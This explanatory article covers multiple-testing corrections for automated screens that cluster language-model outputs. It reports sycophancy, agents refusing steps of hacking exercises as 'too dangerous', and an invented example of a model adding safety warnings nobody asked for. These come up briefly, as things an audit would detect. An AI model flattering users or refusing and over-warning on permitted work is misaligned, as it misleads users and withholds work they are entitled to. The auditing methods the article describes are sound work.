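# Controlling False Discoveries When Screening Thousands of Clusters of Language-Model Behavior

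## What does a screen of model behavior test?

A screen of model behavior is an automated pass over a large collection of a language model's prompts or responses. It groups similar texts into clusters and tests each cluster for behavior that occurs more often than expected. Developers and outside auditors run screens to find behavior that nobody thought to ask about, such as a model being evasive only when questions are in Portuguese. A screen may cover thousands of clusters, and with that many tests, some clusters will look unusual by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Researchers in genomics, neuroscience and health care have long faced it, and AI auditors can use mostly the same corrections.

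### Why auditors search without a list

Developers usually check a model by running a fixed list of evaluations, which covers only the behaviors someone thought to test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good scores.

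A longer list would probably have caught sycophancy, since OpenAI's staff had already discussed it as a risk, but it is harder to imagine a list that would have caught the goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. A news report, *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, cites OpenAI's figures showing that "goblin" rose 175% and "gremlin" 52% after the release of GPT-5.1. The increases were found after a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. A screen is an attempt to find such changes without anyone having to suspect them first.

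### The steps of a screen

Take an invented example. An auditor wants to know where a model adds safety warnings that the user did not ask for.

1. The auditor collects prompts, from real use, from public datasets or from another model that writes them. Here there are 200,000.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbors together. The result here is 5,000 clusters of 40 prompts each (real clusters vary in size).
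3. The model under test answers every prompt once.
4. A judge, which is a second language model, decides for each response whether it contains an unrequested warning. The judge makes mistakes, and they pass into every later count.
5. The auditor compares the count in each cluster with a base rate. In the example the model adds such warnings in 10% of responses across all prompts. To learn what a round of training changed, the auditor would instead compare the model with its earlier version on the same prompts.
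6. The screen ranks the clusters by how surprising their counts are and flags those at the top.

A screen can also cluster the responses, or short descriptions of them that a language model has written. The behavior is then producing a response that falls in a given cluster, and the auditor asks whether one model does this more often than another.

### Patterns and single transcripts

OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, but the rate of such mentions kept rising. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly distinguishes a failure case, which is one bad output, from a failure mode, which is a relationship between inputs and outputs that predicts more bad outputs. Anecdotes are not enough to establish a failure mode.

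A failure case needs no significance test because it claims only that a behavior can occur, and one instance is enough to show that. If a judge reports that an agent deleted a user's files, the auditor only has to check that the judge read the transcript correctly. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, allows for findings of this kind. An evaluator who finds a problem with tool access in a transcript can adjust the test environment without any statistical analysis.

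A few examples are not enough to support a claim that the model does something unusually often. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, warn that exploring logs is not enough to establish rigorous evidence. In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. In several of the low-scoring transcripts, the agent declined a key step, often as "too dangerous". The team then knew that refusals happened, but not how common they were. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals in other phrasings, so to count refusals, the team built a judge that sorts each whole transcript into one of four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

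A screen for rates is bad at detecting rare events. If the model does something terrible in 1% of its responses to a certain kind of prompt, a cluster of 40 such prompts will contain no instance about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). An auditor who worries about such events should read every instance the judge finds, whatever the rank of its cluster.

### The test of one cluster

Write π for the probability that the model adds an unrequested warning when it answers a prompt of the kind found in a given cluster, and π₀ for the base rate, here 0.10. The null hypothesis for that cluster is

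H₀: π ≤ π₀

The null hypothesis H₀ is that, on prompts like these, the behavior is no more frequent than the base rate π₀. A null cluster is one for which H₀ is true. The rate π covers all the responses the model would give to prompts of this kind, not just the 40 in hand, so the share of warnings in the sample can mislead. When the auditor compares two models, the second model's rate on the same cluster replaces π₀. Madras and colleagues also write their null hypotheses in this form, for example that a model asked to summarize a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time.

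Suppose the judge finds warnings in 9 of the 40 responses, or 22.5%. The p-value is the probability, if the cluster is null, of a result at least as extreme as that. If the 40 responses are independent of one another (an assumption that similar prompts can easily break), the count X follows a binomial distribution. At the edge of the null hypothesis, π = 0.10, this gives

p = P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(40, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 9 to 40, ≈ 0.015.

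Four warnings, the number expected in a null cluster at the base rate, would give a p-value of 0.58. Seven would give about 0.10, eight about 0.042 and twelve about 0.0004. These p-values differ from the probability that the cluster is null, which also depends on how many null clusters the screen contains. A p-value for one cluster gives no information about the others.

If the auditor flags every cluster with a p-value of 0.05 or less, a cluster needs at least eight warnings out of 40 to be flagged. A false positive is a null cluster that the screen flags. The screen flags a cluster exactly at the base rate with probability 0.042, slightly below 0.05 because counts are whole numbers. A false negative is a cluster with a real effect that the screen fails to flag. Power is the probability that the screen flags a cluster with a real effect, and it depends on the size of the effect. The screen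 flags a cluster with a true rate of 30% about 94% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% about 56% of the time. A stricter cutoff reduces both false positives and power.

### Many clusters at once

For a screen of m clusters, every outcome falls into one of four cells:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null clusters | U | V | m₀ |
| Clusters with a real effect | T | S | m − m₀ |
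| Total | m − R | R | m |

V counts the false positives and T the false negatives. The auditor sees only m and R, since nobody knows which clusters are null. Three measures of error come from the "Flagged" column:

- The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of flagging at least one null cluster, P(V ≥ 1).
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of null clusters among those flagged in one run, V / max(R, 1). The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion zero when the screen flags nothing.
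- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over hypothetical repetitions of the whole screen, E[FDP].

A tiny screen shows how they differ. Let it have 20 clusters, 15 of them null and 5 with a real effect, and let the auditor run it four times with fresh responses:

| Run | Flagged (R) | Null clusters among them (V) | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
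| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these four runs represented all possible repetitions, the FDR would be 0.15, the average of the last column. The FWER would be 0.50, because two of the four runs flagged at least one null cluster. Power would be 0.55, because the screen flagged 11 of the 20 real effects (five in each run). The false positive rate per test would be only 0.05, because three of the 60 tests of null clusters led to a flag. A screen can therefore have a 5% false positive rate per test and still produce lists that are 15% wrong on average.

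In practice, the auditor runs the screen once. If that were run 3, 40% of the auditor's list would be false discoveries even though the screen's FDR is 15%, and the auditor could not tell this from the list.

### What existing systems test

Published systems differ in the unit they test and in whether they control any of these errors. The definitions above apply almost directly when the unit is a cluster of prompts. For example, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers cluster by cluster and controls the FDR at 5% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the p-value cutoff from the ranked p-values.

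*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a finer unit. It looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each of about 80 million words from web pages, code, papers and books, it builds a vector of 770 numbers: 768 describe the word in its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns 3,000 features and represents each vector as a combination of a few of them. Each feature stands for the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50 of them, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. BehaviorBox keeps a feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities exceeds 0.1, or if the median gap in log-probability exceeds 1, which means one probability is about 2.7 times the other. A language model then labels the remaining groups and discards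 the incoherent ones. In the comparison of Meta's Llama 2 7B with its chat version, 26 features remained.

These cutoffs apply to the size of an effect. They don't measure how often a group of words would show so large a gap if the two models were equally good at that kind of text, so an FWER or FDR can't be derived from them. A feature may also rest on as few as ten words or so. In a follow-up, Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether eight strings suggested by the features also appear more often in one model's free writing. Six of the eight had p < 0.05, which is decent evidence that the features carry over to generated text. The main text describes no correction for the eight tests, and the 3,000 features were not tested for significance.

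*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned features as the unit. Yan, Yu and colleagues trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, and studied how its behavior changed over 25 training steps. They ran the game transcripts through a separate model that already had a sparse autoencoder of about 262,000 features, and correlated each feature's activity with the training step, scoring it in eight ways. The features with the highest scores became candidates, and a language model grouped related ones into "meta-features", such as a growing habit of posing as Napoleon.

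This stage was the first to include a test. Judges saw two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was which, once without the hypothesis and once with it as a hint. A hypothesis passed if the hint raised accuracy with p < 0.05. Twenty-six of 29 meta-features passed, as did 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses drawn from language-model summaries. The main text mentions no correction for these 63 tests or for the search through 262,000 features that preceded most of them.

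The null hypothesis here is that the hint does not help a judge tell early text from late, which is also not a claim about a rate. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages passed easily, improving the judges' performance by 34 percentage points, yet human volunteers did 28 points worse with a foreign-language hint than without it. Yan and colleagues point to samples that contained no instance of the behavior as an explanation.

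Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR of five methods in which a language model searches for behavior patterns and reports those it finds convincing, with no statistical test. The tasks included finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when an image generator favors cats of a certain color. No list of true behaviors exists for any model, so the team tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the resulting p-values. For the same reason, they could not compute power and counted verified discoveries instead. The estimated FDR was 0.4 or more for every method and close to 1 for some. Some of the apparent false discoveries may be real effects too small for 100 queries to confirm, though two different ways of estimating the FDR mostly agreed on average. These methods also let a language model decide what counts as a finding, whereas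 a screen that computes a p-value for each of 5,000 fixed clusters has a known error rate per test, so we can calculate how many false positives to expect.

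## How many surprising clusters does chance alone produce?

Suppose the model in the running example adds an unrequested safety warning to each response with the same 10% probability in all 5,000 clusters, and the 40 responses in each cluster are independent. Every cluster is then null, so every flag is a false positive.

### The expected number of false flags

Let α be the probability that the test flags a null cluster. Each of the m₀ null clusters contributes α false flags on average, and averages add up, so the expected number of false flags is

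E[V] = m₀ · α

For 5,000 null clusters, this gives on average 250 false flags at an error rate of 0.05, 50 at 0.01 and 5 at 0.001. The formula also holds when clusters resemble each other, although the number of false flags may then vary much more from run to run.

In the example the true numbers are lower, since whole-number counts keep the actual error rate below the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.09 flags exactly the same clusters as a cutoff of 0.05, because seven warnings are still too few to pass. The error rate to put into the formula is the probability of reaching the lowest count that passes:

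| Cutoff for p | Warnings needed (of 40) | Actual error rate | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.042 | 210 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0051 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 0.00038 | 1.9 |

In about 25 clusters, at least a quarter of the responses contain warnings, even though the model treats every topic alike. If the clusters are independent, the number flagged at the 0.05 cutoff has a standard deviation of about 14, and most runs will flag between 180 and 240.

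In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the analysis did not correct for the number of spots it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this study and repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The paper correlates many summaries of the network's internal activity on 300 film-review sentences with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Some of the correlations have p < 0.05, even though the network was never trained.

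### The most extreme null cluster

An auditor will probably read the list from the top, so it helps to know how extreme the top null cluster tends to be. A z-score gives a result as the number of standard deviations above its expected value. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a null cluster stays below z with probability Φ(z), and m independent null clusters all stay below z with probability Φ(z)ᵐ. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest score:

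1 − Φ(z) = 1 − 2^(−1/m) ≈ 0.69 / m

For m = 5,000, the right-hand side is about 0.00014 and z is about 3.6. Chance would produce a score that high about once in 7,000 tries in a single planned test, but the highest-scoring null cluster in this screen exceeds it half the time.

| Null clusters (m) | Median of the largest z-score | Median of the largest count (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 9 (22.5%) |
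| 500 | 3.0 | 11 (27.5%) |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 12 (30%) |
| 50,000 | 4.2 | 14 (35%) |
| 500,000 | 4.7 | 15 (37.5%) |

The last column uses the exact binomial distribution, which has a longer right tail than the normal. With 5,000 null clusters, the chance that at least one contains 12 or more warnings is 85%, and the chance of 13 or more is 36%. In a screen of this size, it is therefore not unusual for the top cluster to have three times the base rate.

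The maximum grows slowly, roughly like √(2 ln m) when m is very large. Going from 500 to 50,000 clusters multiplies the number of false flags at a fixed cutoff by 100 but raises the typical top rate only from 27.5% to 35%. A moderately stricter cutoff can therefore make up for a large increase in the number of clusters, and corrections such as Bonferroni's determine how much stricter it has to be.

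### Why cluster size distorts the ranking

Real clusters differ in size. Suppose that half of the 5,000 null clusters contain 10 prompts each and the other half contain 40. To reach a rate of 30%, a small cluster needs at least three warnings, which happens 7% of the time. A large cluster needs at least twelve, which happens 0.04% of the time. The auditor would therefore expect about 175 small clusters to reach that rate, but only about one large cluster. Small clusters are also more common at the low end of the ranking, where about 870 of them will contain no warnings, compared with about 37 large clusters.

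For a given true rate π, the standard error of an observed rate, √(π(1 − π)/n), shrinks as the cluster size n grows. At a true rate of 10%, it is 9.5 percentage points for 10 prompts, 4.7 for 40 and 1.5 for 400. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases where people overlooked this relationship. The US counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are both mostly rural. A county of 100 people lands in the lowest group if nobody dies of the disease and among the highest if one person does. Of the 50 Pennsylvania schools with the best fifth-grade reading scores, six were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected. Advocates of small schools had cited that kind of evidence, but nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the smallest.

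The same problem affects tools that search for subsets of data on which a machine-learning model performs poorly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes one such tool, Slice Finder, warns that in a small sample, many subsets that appear problematic, and the sizes of their effects, are likely to be due to chance.

One remedy is to rank by p-value, which takes cluster size into account. A null cluster of any size has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less; the actual chance is 1.3% for 10 prompts and 4.2% for 40. But among clusters with real effects, this ranking tends to put the large ones first. Sixty warnings in 400 responses (15%) give p ≈ 0.001, while three in 10 (30%) give p ≈ 0.07. At the 0.05 cutoff, the screen would detect a true rate of 15% in a cluster of 400 about nine times in ten, but a true rate of 30% in a cluster of 10 only about one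 time in three.

Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, present this tendency as an advantage. Their tool looks for slices of test data on which a classifier does worse than it does overall, such as everyone aged 33 to 64, or everyone in one job category who works 40 to 43 hours a week. One of its methods fits a decision tree that predicts where the classifier will be wrong and keeps the branches with many errors. The tool then calculates the probability that the same number of records, drawn at random without replacement, would contain so few correct classifications.

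In Ackerman and colleagues' data on German credit applicants, the classifier is right for 230 of 300 records (76.7%). One slice has 14 correct out of 21 (66.7%) and a p-value of about 0.193. They report a p-value of about 0.04 for a slice twice as large with the same accuracy, 28 out of 42. Their formula gives about 0.076, so the larger slice would also miss the 0.05 cutoff, but they are right that size alone makes the same accuracy more significant. In a second data set, on the incomes of US adults, a slice's size outweighs its accuracy. Overall accuracy is about 85%. The classifier is right for 68.8% of a slice of 122 people with certain capital gains and for 79.7% of the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64, yet the second slice has by far the smaller p-value (about 10⁻¹¹³ against 4 × 10⁻⁶).

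Ackerman and colleagues argue that large slices tend to indicate more fundamental problems, and that small ones are more likely to be artefacts of overfitting or simply less interesting. That seems reasonable for a developer deciding where to collect more training data. It suits a safety auditor less well, because a dangerous behavior may be confined to a narrow topic with few prompts.

FreaAI also does not correct for the number of slices it tests. On one data set of frog calls, 1,378 of 1,687 candidate slices from the decision trees passed the significance test at the 0.05 level. We cannot use m₀ · α to estimate how many of these are false, because the tool had already picked the candidates for their low accuracy. Ackerman and colleagues describe the p-value as an initial sanity check and leave correction for multiple testing to later work.

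No simple ranking fully escapes the influence of sample size. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, studied maps that highlight the top tenth of counties, using a home radon survey that measured between 1 and 261 homes per county. They assumed that true radon levels were unrelated to the number of homes measured. By their formula, when the map shows raw averages, a county with one measured home has a 20% chance of being highlighted, and a county with very many has a 7% chance. Pulling each estimate toward the overall average, more strongly where data are scarce, reverses the bias. The chances become about 2% for the county with one measured home and 13% for the county with very many. An auditor should therefore report the number of prompts and the observed rate next to every p-value.

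### Why flagged clusters overstate the effect

If a screen flags clusters because their counts are high, those counts will be too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The 210 or so null clusters with at least eight warnings have an average observed rate of 21.3%, more than double their true rate.

Clusters with real effects suffer from it too. A cluster with a true rate of 20% produces eight warnings on average, but the screen never flags it in the runs where it falls short of the required count. The runs that remain are the lucky ones:

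| True rate | Chance of a flag at 8 or more | Average rate shown when flagged | Chance of a flag at 12 or more | Average rate shown when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (null) | 4.2% | 21.3% | 0.04% | 30.7% |
| 20% | 56% | 24.4% | 9% | 32.1% |
| 30% | 94% | 30.8% | 56% | 35.1% |

With a cutoff of 12 warnings, every flagged cluster has an observed rate of at least 30%, whatever its true rate. The flagged clusters then look much the same, even though their true rates may differ by a factor of three.

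The table follows a general pattern. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that for normally distributed estimates the relative overstatement rises as power falls and as the cutoff becomes stricter. They also show that when power is below 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Corrections for multiple testing make the cutoff stricter, so they reduce false flags but worsen the exaggeration in the flags that remain.

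Errors also accumulate when someone adds up the effects of the flagged clusters. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, cites earlier work on online A/B tests in which summing the effects of only the significant experiments overestimated their total impact. In the all-null screen, the flagged clusters together contain about 950 more warnings than the base rate predicts. That excess is entirely due to chance, so an auditor would be wrong to report it as the extent of the problem.

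The simplest remedy is to collect fresh responses for the flagged clusters and estimate the rate from those alone. Another is shrinkage, which van Zwet and Cator recommend. If b is the observed excess over the base rate, se its standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true excesses across clusters, the shrunken estimate is

b* = b · τ² / (τ² + se²)

For a cluster with 12 warnings in 40 responses, b is 20 percentage points and se is about 4.7. If true rates vary across clusters with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, b* is about 10.5 points, and the estimated rate drops from 30% to 20.5%. If every cluster is null, τ is zero and every estimate returns to the base rate. The method depends on a good value for τ and a roughly normal spread of true effects. The spread may not be normal if most clusters are null and a few have large effects.

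### Why a persuasive description is not evidence

Suppose the top cluster contains questions about garden chemicals, and 12 of its 40 responses carry a warning. A language model asked to summarize the cluster might write that the model under test has become overcautious about pesticides. But the cluster has a clear topic because the clustering algorithm grouped similar prompts, and it would have the same topic if only four responses had carried a warning. A plausible description is evidence of a real effect only to the extent that clusters with no real effect are less likely to produce an equally plausible one.

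People easily find explanations for noise. Wainer points out that people could attribute the low cancer rates in some rural counties to clean air and fresh food, and the high rates in neighboring rural counties to poverty and poor medical care. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 computer science students groups of images that an object detector had mostly got wrong, and asked them to describe where the detector fails. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on new images that fitted it. For groups found by two search algorithms, 61% of the descriptions were correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, so a better fit made no visible difference, though the study is too small to rule out a weak relationship.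 Even when the group was a random sample of the detector's errors, the students found a description that fitted 8.8 of the 20 images on average.

Automated descriptions have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore does not show that the features reflect anything a model has learned.

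Asking a judge to confirm the description against the same responses does not help much either. Those responses do contain 12 warnings about garden chemicals, so an accurate judge will agree that the model warned often. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared methods for describing differences between two models. They treated this kind of agreement only as a consistency check, and tested whether a description generalizes on 500 prompts that were not used to produce it. They also scored how interesting a description was separately from how accurate it was.

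A cluster's description can be some evidence of a real difference if it matches a prediction made before the screen. If the developer had just trained the model on cautious answers about chemicals, the auditor would have good reason to take the garden cluster more seriously than its p-value alone suggests. A description written after the count is known gives no such reason, because a language model will write one for any cluster. Pope and colleagues had a language model describe how two models differed in each of 135 groups of prompts. When the second model was a version of the first trained extensively on reasoning, an average of 108 descriptions passed a test on new prompts. When the second model was instead a version trained to forget the Harry Potter books, the language model again wrote 135 descriptions, but none passed.

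## What do Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee?

An auditor who wants fewer false flags needs a stricter cutoff than 0.05. Bonferroni's correction sets a cutoff that limits the FWER, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sets one that limits the FDR. Both need valid p-values, meaning that a null cluster has a p-value of c or less with probability at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. The binomial p-values of the running example meet this condition if responses within a cluster are independent.

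### Bonferroni and Holm

With m clusters, Bonferroni's correction flags those with a p-value of α/m or less. For 5,000 clusters and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.00001, and a cluster of 40 prompts needs 15 warnings to reach it. The proof takes one line, with the sum running over the m₀ null clusters:

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α/m) ≤ m₀ · α/m ≤ α

The first step is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is true however the events are related, so Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any dependence between the clusters, as Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*. If the auditor knows that the clusters are independent, they can instead use Šidák's slightly looser cutoff, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). Here it is 0.0000103, which still requires 15 warnings.

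Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's without further assumptions. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. It flags every cluster before that point. By the union bound, all m₀ null p-values exceed α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, Holm's method has flagged only real effects before it reaches the first null cluster, so at least m₀ clusters remain and the cutoff is at most α/m₀. The null cluster's p-value exceeds this cutoff, so the method stops without a false positive.

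Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, but the gain is tiny in a large screen with few real effects. After 19 flags among 5,000 clusters, the cutoff has risen only from 0.05/5,000 to 0.05/4,981. The method would have to flag about 2,300 clusters before 14 warnings were enough to flag another.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed their procedure for controlling the FDR in 1995, although *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010) notes that Eklund had used the same rule for another multiple testing problem in the early 1960s. For a chosen FDR level q, it works as follows:

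1. Rank the p-values from the smallest to the largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i·q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value passes, and flag the i clusters with the smallest p-values. If none passes, flag nothing.

The cutoff i·q/m comes from a rough estimate of the false discovery proportion. If the screen flags every cluster with a p-value of t or less, it should flag at most about m·t null clusters. If it flags i clusters in total, the estimated null share is m·t/i, which equals q when t = i·q/m. BH picks the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q.

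A screen of ten clusters is small enough to work by hand. Let each contain 40 prompts, with the base rate at 10% as before and both α and q at 0.05:

| Rank | Warnings | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | BH cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.00009 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0155 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.0155 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
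| 5 | 8 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the screen flags the first five clusters. Bonferroni's correction flags only the first, because the second p-value is just above 0.005. Holm's method flags the first two and stops at the third. BH flags the first four. The third p-value is above its own cutoff of 0.015, but the fourth passes, and BH flags every cluster up to and including the last one that passes.

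Hemerik's example with real data has 279 tests, one for each variable in a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. At the 0.05 level, 36 of the variables are significant under both Bonferroni's and Holm's methods, and 58 are significant under BH.

### Why BH controls the FDR

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent p-values. If BH flags R clusters, a null cluster i contributes 1/R to the false discovery proportion when it is one of them and 0 otherwise.

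Now replace pᵢ with zero, leave the other p-values alone, and let Rᵢ be the number of flags that BH would then give. If BH had already flagged cluster i, this replacement doesn't change the number of flags. So BH flags cluster i as part of a list of r clusters exactly when pᵢ ≤ r·q/m and Rᵢ = r. Since Rᵢ depends only on the other clusters, it is independent of pᵢ, and the average contribution of cluster i is

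Σ (1/r) · P(pᵢ ≤ r·q/m) · P(Rᵢ = r) ≤ Σ (1/r) · (r·q/m) · P(Rᵢ = r) = q/m

with r running from 1 to m. A longer list loosens the cutoff by a factor of r, but each false positive on it then counts for only 1/r, and the two effects cancel. Adding up the m₀ null clusters gives

FDR ≤ (m₀/m) · q ≤ q

The proof uses independence when it multiplies the two probabilities. BH also controls the FDR under some kinds of positive dependence, and a stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, controls it under any kind of dependence. Hemerik remarks that BH often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided p-values, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) reports that BH can fail to do so for correlated two-sided tests of normally distributed data.

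BH's guarantee is also only an average over repetitions of the screen. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a fraction γ of a given list is null is at most q/γ. At q = 0.05, at least half of the list is null in no more than 10% of runs. If every cluster is null, flagging any cluster makes the false discovery proportion 1, so the FDR equals the FWER, and BH would return an empty list at least 95% of the time.

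### Three rules on 5,000 clusters

Suppose now that the model has a real habit. In 100 of the 5,000 clusters it adds unrequested warnings to 30% of its responses, and in the other 4,900 it stays at the base rate of 10%. If all clusters are independent, the average results are:

| Rule | Cutoff for p | Warnings needed (of 40) | Real clusters flagged | Null clusters flagged | Null share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
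| No correction | 0.05 | 8 | 94 | 205 | 68% |
| BH, q = 0.05 | about 0.0006 | 12 | 56 | 1.9 | 3% |
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 0.00001 | 15 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

BH's threshold is 12 warnings. About 58 clusters have at least that many, so the cutoff is 58 × 0.05/5,000 = 0.00058, and the p-value for 12 warnings is below it at 0.00038. About 76 clusters have at least 11 warnings, which raises the cutoff to 0.00076, but the p-value for 11 warnings is above it at 0.0015. The FDR is about 3% instead of 5% mainly because counts are whole numbers. For the same reason, Bonferroni's FWER is only 1.7%.

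Without a correction, two flags in three are false, so an auditor who reads the whole list will waste most of the effort. Bonferroni's list almost certainly contains no false flags, but it leaves out 81 of the 100 real clusters. Every cluster on it also has an observed rate of at least 37.5%, although the true rate is 30%. BH finds about three times as many real clusters as Bonferroni, with about two false flags.

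These false leads are concentrated near the bottom of BH's list. Among clusters with exactly 12 warnings, we would expect about 13.7 real clusters and 1.4 null ones, so nearly one in ten is null. Among those with 15 or more, fewer than one in a thousand is null. BH's guarantee covers the list as a whole, so an auditor can't pick one cluster from the bottom and claim a 5% chance of error.

Statistical software often reports an adjusted p-value for each cluster, which is the smallest level at which the procedure would flag it. Bonferroni's adjusted p-value is m·p, capped at 1. BH's depends on the rest of the screen, which is why Hemerik warns that adjusted p-values have no independent meaning. In this screen, a cluster with 12 warnings has a BH-adjusted p-value of about 0.033. BH flags it at q = 0.05 only if it also flags at least 38 other clusters. In the all-null screen, only about two clusters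 would reach 12 warnings, so a cluster with the same 40 responses would almost never be flagged. Hemerik also stresses that the auditor has to fix the level before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards can void the guarantee.

### How easy discoveries help doubtful ones

Because BH's cutoff rises with the number of flags, obvious discoveries make it easier for doubtful clusters to be flagged. Suppose the auditor adds 500 clusters of plainly dangerous requests, to which the model always attaches a warning, and keeps the base rate at 10%. BH flags all 500, which raises its cutoff to about 0.0055, and ten warnings are now enough to flag a cluster.

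The list then contains about 605 clusters, of which 25 (4%) are null, which is consistent with BH's guarantee. But among the original 5,000 clusters, BH now flags about 80 real ones and 25 null ones, so 24% of those flags are false. A reader who skips the 500 obvious clusters, as most readers would, is left with a list whose share of false flags is far above the stated 5%. Adding null clusters instead makes BH stricter. With another 5,000 of them, the required count would rise to 13 and BH would find only about 42 of the 100 real clusters.

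The auditor should therefore decide in advance which clusters belong together and run BH separately on topics where everyone expects the behavior. Bonferroni's cutoff depends on the number of tests but not on their results, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Estimating the share of null clusters

BH holds the FDR at (m₀/m) · q or less, so it is stricter than necessary when many clusters have real effects. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes this slack and mentions a modification by Storey and colleagues that makes use of it. The idea is to estimate the share of null clusters from the large p-values, since real effects rarely produce them:

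π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m · (1 − λ))

The auditor then runs BH at level q/π̂₀. (A version with a proof of FDR control for independent p-values adds 1 to the count in the numerator.)

In the running example, let λ be 0.577, the p-value for a cluster with four warnings. About 2,073 clusters have three warnings or fewer, so their p-values are above λ. If all 5,000 clusters were null, we would expect 2,116 above λ. The ratio of these counts is 0.98, which matches the true share of null clusters. Dividing 0.05 by 0.98 gives 0.051, so the correction changes nothing here. It matters when differences are common, as in Pope and colleagues' comparison of a model with its reasoning-trained version. If only a fifth of the clusters in such a screen were null, BH at 0.05 would hold the FDR to 0.01, so the auditor could run it at 0.25 and still keep the FDR at 0.05.

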